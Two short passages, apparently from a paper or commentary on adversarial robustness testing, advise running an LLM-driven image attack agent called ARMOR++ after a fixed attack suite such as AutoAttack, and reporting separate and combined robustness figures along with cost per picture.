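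An agent like ARMOR++ is best used as an extra attack after the fixed suite. The tester runs the suite on every picture, runs the agent only on the pictures the classifier still labels correctly, and publishes the results for the suite alone and for the two combined. Readers can use the suite's figure to compare classifiers and the combined figure as a tighter upper bound on robustness. The combined figure is valid even if the agent made more attempts on some pictures than on others, as long as every successful attack stays within the stated budget.

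For a tester, the agent's value depends on how many more pictures it gets misclassified for the time it takes, whether or not the language model caused the extra successes. ARMOR++ succeeded on 199 pictures that AutoAttack-PGD had missed, perhaps using a larger budget for some of them, and took about 75 seconds of GPU time per picture, not counting the language models. If a recent transfer attack succeeded on as many in less time, a tester should run that attack first.
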